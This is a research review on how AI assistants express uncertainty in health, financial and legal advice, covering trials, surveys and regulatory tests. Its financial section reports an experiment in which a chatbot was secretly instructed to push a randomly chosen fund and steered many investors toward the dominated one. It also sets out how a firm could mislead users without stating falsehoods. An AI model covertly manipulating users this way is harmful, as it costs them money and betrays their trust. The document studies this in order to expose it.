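*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) reports a hospital trial in Türkiye that randomly assigned 120 people awaiting surgery to one of two conversations with a nurse. In one, the nurse explained that AI supports health professionals but does not replace them, that its information may be general or uncertain, and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. In the other, the nurse talked about routine preparation for surgery. Neither group's care involved an AI system.

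Shortly before surgery, patients who had heard the talk about AI had an average anxiety score of 9.3 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 12.5 for those who had heard the ordinary talk. After adjusting for initial anxiety, the difference was 2.6 points. Patients who heard about AI also reported less uncertainty about it, scoring 7.3 compared with 11.7 on a similar scale.

Both groups talked with a nurse, and the same six nurses held equal numbers of each conversation, so a nurse's presence alone can't explain the difference. But the conversation about AI lasted 47 seconds longer on average, the nurses knew which conversation was being tested, and nobody measured how warm or reassuring they were. The uncertainty questions also closely followed the script of the AI conversation, which the other group had never heard.

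The message itself told patients that professionals would interpret any AI information for them. A chatbot can't promise that to someone alone at home. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the clinician's support, researchers would need to give some patients the explanation on a screen and others the same words from a nurse, and compare both with groups that got no explanation. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen think the effect size is probably inflated. They also point out that feeling less uncertain could mean understanding AI's limits better or being wrongly sure about them.

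### Evidence from real health decisions

Most of the evidence on formats comes from situations where nobody's health was at stake.

| Format | Health setting in the experiments | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges in words | Yes-or-no medical questions | Accuracy, agreement, searches |
| Confidence score, diagram or shaded words | Yes-or-no medical questions | Accuracy, agreement, searches |
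| Confidence labels and percentages | A screenshot about labetalol | Ratings of trust and accuracy |
| Risk cards | Five prepared conversations | Trust, confidence about when to rely on AI |
| Fact-checking button | A scripted chat with false claims | Trust, use of the button |
| Clarifying questions | People's own health questions | Preference between two assistants |
| Explanation by a nurse | Patients awaiting surgery | Anxiety, sense of control |
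| Lists with a known error rate | None (objects, emotions and names) | Accuracy, time |

The studies of clarifying questions and of the nurse's explanation concerned people's own health, but neither recorded a treatment decision. The hedges and shaded words affected decisions, but only about quiz questions. None of these experiments tested whether the way an assistant expresses doubt changes what people do about their own illnesses.

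*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Thirty said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it, both lower rates than for search engines or health websites. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a review of triage tools used by patients, describes one study in which 53% of people whose cases the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or found care elsewhere, but an experiment that records only whether people agree with the advice would miss anyone who agreed with "go now" but stayed at home.

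## Financial advice

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a survey of 4,000 American consumers in which 51% reported using AI for financial advice or information. An assistant that gives financial advice has to communicate both kinds of uncertainty described earlier. The first is chance, which here means market risk, the possibility that a sound investment turns out badly. The second is lack of knowledge, the possibility that the assistant has a rule, a fee or a calculation wrong.

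Market risk makes bad financial advice unusually hard to notice, even compared with bad advice in medicine, which also involves chance. Savers can't judge the advice by the result, because a good fund can lose money and a poor one can make a profit.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one answer

Suppose a British saver has £25,000 and asks how to invest their "£25,000 ISA allowance" for ten years. An ISA is an account in which savings grow free of tax, and the law limits how much a person can pay in each year. The assistant believes the limit is £20,000 but isn't certain, and it suggests a fund of shares. In this invented example, it could express its two uncertainties separately:

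| | Market risk | Doubt about the advice |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant writes | "In 80 of 100 possible futures, £20,000 in this fund becomes between £17,000 and £52,000. In about 20, you end up with less than you paid in." | "I think the yearly limit is £20,000, not £25,000, but it can change and I may be out of date." |
| What would settle it | Nothing available today | The government's page on ISAs |
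| What the saver can do | Invest less, or keep some cash | Check before paying in |

A single score would hide the difference between doubt about the rules and market risk. If the assistant is 90% sure of the limit and the saver has an 80% chance of avoiding a loss, the chance that the limit is right and the saver avoids a loss is 72%. A saver who reads "72% confident" as market risk has no reason to look up the limit, while one who reads it as doubt about the rules might look them up and then feel sure of making money.

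The range reflects chance, but it also depends on the assumption that the fund returns 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. If the true average is 3%, the chance of a loss rises from about one in five to about one in three. An honest answer would state the assumption as well as the range.

According to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, the consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions in September 2025. One was how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance, although the limit was £20,000. Which? reported that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

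Financial rules also go out of date. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT gave £85,000 as the limit on savings protected if a bank fails, months after it had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. Comparing repeated answers might not reveal the error, as with a wrongly learned dose. Telling a saver "This was the limit in early 2025" would probably help more than a confidence percentage, because it gives them a specific reason to check.

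### Whether people can read a range of outcomes

As the experiments on forecasts showed, adding a range doesn't usually put people off advice, but they may not understand the range. *Testing an Investment Simulation Tool* (Knebel-Seitz, 2026), a paper from the German research institute ZEW, tested a simplified version of the graphs that online brokers show their customers. In February and March 2024, 544 German smartphone users aged 18 to 55 tried the tool, which involved no AI. They could change how much to save each month and how much of it to put into shares. The graph showed their projected savings over 20 years on average, in the best 5 of 100 cases and in the worst 5.

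After a slide show that explained each feature, participants answered three questions by reading values off the graph. Two required changing a setting first. The table separates participants by whether they had correctly answered three basic questions about interest, inflation and spreading risk.

| Questions about the graph | Everyone | All three finance questions right | At least one finance question wrong |
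|---|---|---|---|
| None right | 34.0% | 15.2% | 51.6% |
| All three right | 44.7% | 63.5% | 27.1% |

Half of the participants saw the same graph with trees in place of savings and did about equally well, so financial jargon wasn't the main obstacle. Of those who got the first question wrong, 27% were "very sure" of their answer, so people didn't always know that they had misread the graph. On average, participants rated it 7.2 out of 10 for ease of understanding, so a developer who only asked users whether they liked the display would think it was working.

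Some of the failures may be due to a lack of effort, since participants earned nothing for correct answers and about three in ten never touched the controls on the second question. The questions tested only whether people could read the graph, not whether they would invest more sensibly with it.

The European Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020), a larger test that did look at choices, covered 7,684 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. They compared investment products using the information sheets that European law requires. One version of the sheet added probabilities in the form "XX in 10 chance of doing worse" than a given outcome. With this version, more people correctly answered how often an investment would beat its favourable scenario. The share rose by 11 percentage points for insurance-based investments, 9 for funds and 4 for structured products, whose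 returns follow complicated formulas.

But the probabilities didn't improve people's choices. With either version, roughly 70% picked the better of two similar products, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities helped comprehension a little, but most people still got most of the questions wrong. With the ordinary sheet, only 24% could tell which of two funds guaranteed a positive return, compared with 31% with the probabilities. Many people seem to have chosen a product without understanding what it promised.

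Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen a simpler format. Its *DISC 5.7 Presenting the finalised risk and return score* (2026) requires firms to show a score from 1 to 10 on a horizontal line, and advises them to consider explaining the score's limits. The rules are part of a regime that starts on 8 June 2027. The FCA's *Review of how well pre-sale investment disclosure documents work for consumers* found the current documents too difficult for most people. A score is easy to read but, like a "high confidence" label, doesn't give the probability a saver needs for a particular decision.

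Other tests have measured success by the amount invested. In an experiment for TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024), adding long-run returns to a risk warning raised the amount invested by 21% among women and 7% among men. TISA is a trade body for the savings and investment industry, which earns more when people invest more. Some participants had probably been too cautious, but the figures can't show how many made a better decision.

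### Confidence in a share price

These displays describe an investment's risk. *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) instead tested a display of the AI's confidence in its own prediction. In the study, 184 people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy, sell or hold shares, and earned £0.50 for each correct decision. The AI was a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. It predicted whether a share would be worth more in seven days and showed its confidence as a percentage.

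Each person made four decisions, one without an explanation and one with each of three kinds:

- **Inductive:** three similar days from the past, with the prediction for each.
- **Abductive:** a table of market indicators, coloured by how strongly each one pushed the prediction up or down.
- **Deductive:** a rule, such as a set of thresholds that the indicators had crossed.

The table shows how often people decided correctly. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published regression results.

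| Explanation | AI's confidence low (12–55%) | AI's confidence high (75–90%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | about 38% |
| Inductive | about 48% | 43% |
| Abductive | about 38% | 53% |
| Deductive | about 41% | 51% |

Cau and colleagues conclude that an assistant should give abductive or deductive explanations when its confidence is high and no explanation when it is low. The evidence for this is weak. Even the best combinations of confidence and explanation led to decisions that were barely better than tossing a coin. Each figure is based on only about 92 decisions, so a ten-point gap between two of them could easily be due to chance.

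The confidence percentage also couldn't help participants judge whether the AI was right, because the researchers chose cases in which it was wrong half the time at both high and low confidence. In testing, the model had been right about 71% of the time. Participants still ranked the AI's prediction about equally with the share-price charts when confidence was high, but said the charts had helped them most when it was low. Everyone saw a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether having one is better than having none.

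Another problem is that Cau and colleagues calculated the percentage only from the model's lack of knowledge and left out the randomness of the market. A trader who saw "90%" would naturally take it as the chance that the price would move as predicted, which depends on both. An assistant could report the two kinds of uncertainty separately, although naming the kind made no significant difference in the earlier experiment on house prices.

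### When the adviser has a motive

All of these formats are designed for an adviser that is trying to help. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when it isn't. They ran an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, 2,100 of whom played investors in the four main groups. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but had different fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each contribution and 9% of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

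| Invested each period | Left after fees in Fund A | Left after fees in Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| 100 units | 89.2 | 91.2 |

Changes in the index multiplied both amounts equally, so in every possible market Fund A was better for anyone investing 66 units or less and Fund B was better for everyone else. Economists call the worse fund "dominated". Because market risk didn't affect which fund was better, the experiment can measure bad advice cleanly.

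Some investors got no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, that was secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. One version was just an AI adviser. The other belonged to the investor's bank, and investors learned that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Other groups talked to people who earned a commission if the investor picked a particular fund. Among investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund.

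| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot shifted people's choices by more than 20 percentage points in one direction and nearly 30 in the other. Knowing about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Being able to choose well without advice didn't protect people either. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot argued for the worse fund.

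For someone who invested everything, choosing the worse fund cost only about 6 pence on average, which may have made people less careful. The disclosure was also vague, because investors didn't know which fund earned the bank its bonus. A more specific warning might work better, although Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment with sponsored products in which explicit disclosure did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence.

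No group saw a statement of uncertainty, but the results suggest that one might not help much. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. An honest confidence estimate could have exposed the problem, but the company that writes the instructions also decides what users see.

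Such a company could mislead people without saying anything false. It could show a range of possible returns, which would look almost the same for both funds, or say that "nobody can predict the market", which is true but draws attention away from a fee difference that is certain. Customers couldn't detect the deception from their returns either. Someone who invested 100 units a period in the worse fund could end up with anything from 376 to 1,479 units, depending on the index, and the better fund would have given them only about 2% more.

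Users who suspect a motive should also discount a stated percentage. Suppose an honest assistant is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, while one working for commission is right half the time when it makes the same claim. A user who thinks either is equally likely should treat "90%" as 70%, which makes the honest assistant's estimate less useful too. To restore its usefulness, an outside auditor would have to check calibration on the recommendations an assistant gives under its real instructions, since this chatbot would have scored very well on a test with neutral questions.

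Greubel and colleagues propose checking the product a firm recommends. Under their rule, a firm could not recommend a fund if an equivalent one did at least as well in every outcome, unless it documented a reason specific to the customer. They also suggest investigating when customers are unusually dissatisfied, but this signal looks weak because average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

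### A banker alongside the AI

Banks can also put a person between the AI and the customer. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at two branches of a large German savings bank in October and November 2021. For each of ten personal loans, 130 customers were given €100 to lend or keep. They decided once alone and again after seeing advice. At least a tenth of them would receive real money from one of their decisions.

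The AI was a neural network that predicted which borrowers would default and was right 73% of the time in testing. One group of customers saw the AI's recommendations and risk ratings, and another saw advice from bankers who had used the AI's ratings but had the final say. Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. The difference was 21.3 points for riskier loans but wasn't statistically significant for safer ones.

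The AI alone and the bankers working with the AI were each right on seven of the ten loans, so the bankers did not make the advice more accurate. On the four loans where both gave identical recommendations, customers followed 79% of the advice from the banker with the AI and 68% of the advice from the AI alone. A third group received the joint advice but was told only about the banker, and followed it about as often as the group told about both.

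So people didn't seem to think that two advisers were better than one. In an online follow-up with 100 people in 2024, Yang and colleagues found evidence that the banker's involvement worked mainly by making people more comfortable relying on the advice, especially when they were unsure. The banker's presence had an effect even though both AI groups at the bank had read how accurate the AI was.

The extra reliance helped here because the advice was mostly good. With a worse AI, the same reassurance would have cost customers money, and they could least afford to lose it on the riskiest loans. A bank that writes "reviewed by an adviser" under an AI's recommendation should therefore be able to show that the review catches errors.

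At Bayreuth, by contrast, people followed the chatbot more than the human advisers. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the Bayreuth chatbot could give arguments for its advice in conversation, while the bank's customers in 2021 saw only a recommendation and a risk rating. When Greubel and colleagues had an AI model rate the conversations, it scored the chatbot's as considerably more persuasive than the human advisers'.

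Formal assurances may matter less than a human adviser or a good argument. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), people entrusted an average of about €51,700 to an AI adviser with no quality guarantee, €54,500 to a certified one and €56,000 to one whose correctness had been formally proved, but these differences were not statistically significant. They entrusted €59,700 to a human adviser, significantly more than the average across the AI advisers.

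Style can also suggest expertise that isn't there, since any chatbot can learn to write like a financial planner. Kapadia and colleagues had 285 American adults rate the same recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. Participants liked the planner's style most, even without a label, and style affected ratings of the message and its safety more consistently than the named source did. The study did not measure participants' decisions.

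### Debt, tax, pensions and insurance

A limited search found no experiment on how an AI should express uncertainty in advice about debt, tax, pensions or insurance. The regulators' tests above concern the risk of investment products, not doubt about an adviser's answer. The closest study on pensions, by Westerbeek and colleagues (2025), did not involve AI. According to Knebel-Seitz, they compared three pictures of uncertain retirement income and found that people considered dot plots more complex than the other two, but insightful.

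The evidence on the other subjects is about errors. *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe) discusses a Which? test of five chatbots on 15 personal finance questions. The chatbots did well on settled facts, such as how much the state pension is worth, and badly on current savings rates, where some recommended accounts that didn't exist. When asked how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, most of them sensibly requested the person's income and deposit.

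The chatbots did worse when the missing fact was the user's country. Asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is an American rule. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who followed the answer could leave out a heart problem from last year and have a claim refused. As with the user who writes only "I feel dizzy", the chatbots needed to ask for the missing fact, here where the user lived, or begin the answer with "if you live in the United States".

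## Legal advice

Almost every legal answer depends on the country. An answer can also be wrong because the law has changed, a court would read the rule differently, or the user left out an important fact. A user would deal with each problem differently, so a single confidence percentage for all of them isn't much help.

### A tenant with a dog

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, put the same tenancy question to a lawyer and to ChatGPT-4o. In the question, a landlord is threatening to evict a tenant for keeping a dog. The contract has a "no pets" clause, but the landlord had said a dog was fine. The lawyer replied that a spoken promise might have changed the contract, but that this is hard to argue, especially if the contract says changes must be in writing.

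Suppose an assistant tells the tenant that the promise allows them to keep the dog. In this invented example, the answer is right only if four things are true:

| What has to be true | Chance | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant lives in England, whose law the answer uses | 90% | Asking the tenant |
| The law hasn't changed since the model learned it | 90% | The current legislation |
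| The contract doesn't say that changes must be in writing | 60% | Reading the contract |
| A court would accept the spoken promise | 60% | Only a ruling, though a housing lawyer could narrow the doubt |

If these points are independent, the answer has a 29% chance of being right. The tenant can't tell from "29% confident" what to do next. Reading the contract takes five minutes and would either raise the figure to 49% or drop it to nearly zero, while confirming that the tenant lives in England would raise it only to 32%. Even if the first three points all turn out well, the tenant has a 40% chance of losing.

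A more useful reply would connect each doubt to something the tenant can do:

"If you rent in England, it matters whether your contract says that changes must be in writing. If it does, the promise probably won't help you. If it doesn't, a judge could go either way, so I'd keep any message in which your landlord agreed to the dog. The rules on pets and eviction have changed recently and my information may be out of date, so I'd also check the government's guide. Have you received a notice, and what date is on it?"

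The Renters' Rights Act 2025 changed both sets of rules in England, so the spoken promise may no longer be the tenant's best argument. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own tenancy laws. But the tenant asked only about "UK law", and neither the lawyer nor ChatGPT asked where the tenant lived.

### Doubts that assistants leave out

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics that named no country, such as unemployment insurance. With no further instructions, the four American models assumed US rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Nearly all their other answers compared several countries or described general principles.

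When the researchers told all seven models to give one direct answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. A developer who asks for short, direct answers may therefore stop an assistant from mentioning that it doesn't know the user's country. A Chinese speaker renting in London could then get the rules for China. Real questions often contain more clues about the country than these prompts did, such as a price in pounds. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the location or begin by stating which country the answer assumes.

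Models also overlook missing facts. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), standard models still decided whether someone was eligible under a legal rule when researchers had withheld a fact the rule required. Because a model can find the correct rule without noticing that it lacks a fact needed to apply it, a link to the right law could make a wrong answer look well supported. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly warns that a source can be on the right topic without supporting the claim. When the place, dates or stage of a case are missing, it recommends giving limited information about procedure and asking for the missing details.

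Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that standard tests of legal AI rarely reveal this weakness because experts have already selected and ordered the facts in the questions. They describe an experiment with a mock online court in which lay people reported relevant details less effectively than lawyers given the same facts. They also cite research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they couldn't answer. Higher scores on legal tests therefore don't show that an assistant will notice what a tenant has left out.

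### Predicting what a court would do

A percentage seems best suited to uncertainty about how a court would rule, but lawyers disagree about whether to give one. The Illinois Bar Journal's *Don't be an oddsmaker* (2011) reports one Chicago lawyer's view that lawyers probably aren't competent to give clients such figures.

Robert Rothkopf, who runs a firm that funds lawsuits, argues that words are worse than numbers. For *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1* (2018), his firm asked lawyers and people who use legal advice to put percentages on common legal phrases, and received 250 responses. Their figures for "significant likelihood" ranged from below 25% to nearly 100%. People who receive advice tended to give higher figures than lawyers did. A lawyer might use "good prospects" to mean 55% while the client understands 73%. Ignoring costs, the lawyer would then value a £10,000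 claim at £5,500 and the client would value it at £7,300, so the client might refuse a £6,500 settlement that the lawyer thought generous.

However, a percentage is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* argues that lawyers' estimates for the same case will often vary widely, because each estimate depends strongly on how that lawyer would decide the case. An experiment with 215 law students largely supported this. An assistant's percentage could have the same flaw, since a model's confidence rating can reflect how strongly the model favours an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

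The rest of an assistant's answer also affects how people act on the odds it gives. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that clients were more likely to reject a settlement when lawyers detailed how they might win, and tended to accept one when lawyers described how they might lose. An assistant that writes three paragraphs on a tenant's best arguments and one line on the risks could therefore encourage the tenant to fight a weak case.

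People's expected odds of winning may also affect whether they get a lawyer. In survey experiments reported in *Retaining Counsel* (Liu, Engel and Chang), people were more inclined to hire one when they expected a close case than when they thought their chances were very high or very low. An assistant that reports a 60% chance as 90% could therefore discourage someone from getting help they need.

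### Why people may prefer a chatbot's advice

Schneiders and colleagues used the dog question and 17 others, about traffic, planning and property law, in three experiments with 288 UK residents. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the advice. In the first two experiments, people rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

| Experiment | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
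|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference for ChatGPT was statistically significant in both groups that didn't know the source. If the differences in people's ratings follow a normal distribution, about 71% of people in the first and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT the higher average rating. Naming the source removed most of the gap, mainly by raising the lawyers' ratings. People who knew the advice came from a chatbot were no less willing to act on it.

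In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or a language model had written each piece of advice. Their AUC was 0.59, only slightly better than chance.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the ratings can't show whether people relied too much on the chatbot. Their published examples give some reason for concern. One user asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name as if it were a real law, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984.

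Differences in style may explain part of the preference. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on an index of difficulty. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, said in Lawyers Weekly's *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds* that people may like the chatbot's conciseness and apparent sophistication. In the first two experiments, three of ChatGPT's 18 answers also opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed for the third experiment.

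Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers tend to hedge, partly because clients can sue them for negligence, whereas language models often sound overconfident. But both answers to the dog question included hedges. ChatGPT wrote that the landlord's consent "could constitute a waiver" and that the outcome depended on the specifics. The lawyer identified a clause that could defeat the tenant's argument. Naming the clause is much more useful because the tenant can look for it, but it may be less reassuring. The experiments didn't vary hedging separately, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed.

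### How many people use the advice and act on it

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, surveyed more than 900 people. It found that 21% had used a chatbot for legal advice, and the "vast majority" of them considered the advice credible and acted on it. In an experiment, also part of the thesis, participants read a legal scenario and asked a chatbot for advice. Beforehand, some saw a weak, medium or strong warning, some saw a claim about GPT-4's performance on the American bar exam, and some saw neither. Neither the warnings nor the claim significantly changed trust, although the stronger warnings showed modest, inconclusive effects. The warnings resembled the standing disclaimers on popular chatbots.

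The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of these (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The survey did not measure how many acted on the advice.

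Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, but were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Most could therefore have checked the chatbot's answers against another source, although they may not have done so.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% described an independent check of the AI's advice, and 19.6% asked other Reddit users to assess it. The true rates may be higher, since people don't report everything they do. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because the AI had invented the court's address.

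In about one post in ten, people compared answers from several models. This can expose an error that only one model makes, but it may miss a wrong assumption that the models share. Wang and Suresh tested seven models, and all were more likely to assume US rules when the prompt was in English. A British tenant could therefore get the same American rule from two chatbots and take their agreement as confirmation.

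### What could carry over from other fields

A limited search found no experiment that varied how an assistant expresses uncertainty in legal advice to lay people. The nearest evidence comes from plea-bargain experiments that used charts. In one, neither showing uncertainty nor changing its format significantly affected people's decisions.

The medical findings seem most likely to apply to legal questions that people can look up, such as whether a rule is still in force. "I'm not sure, but" led people to search more about medical questions, and a tenant can similarly search for the current rules. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues often treated displayed uncertainty and other signs, such as irrelevant links, as cues to slow down and cross-check. But a lay person may find it harder to tell whether a law on the right topic supports the answer.

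Delay can also be dangerous when there is a deadline. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a tenant has 28 days to reply to a court claim, with a 20% chance that the limit is 14. "28 days (80% confident)" states this doubt accurately, but a tenant who waits three weeks has a one in five chance of missing the deadline. A tenant told "Reply within 14 days, because the limit may be that short" can meet the deadline in either case. An assistant should give the safe date first and then explain its doubt.

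The finding that people can learn to correct an AI's confidence scores is less relevant to legal advice, because a tenant may have only one case and wait months for the result. If the case settles, nobody learns how the judge would have ruled, so developers also have fewer outcomes to check calibration against.

The results on bus times may not apply here either, because a passenger who misses one bus can do better the next day. A tenant who loses their home may have no second chance, so it makes sense to get help even when the risk is small. But telling a tenant to see a solicitor is of little use if they can't afford one and the nearest free adviser has no appointment before the deadline. The assistant would also need to explain how to reply to the court in time.
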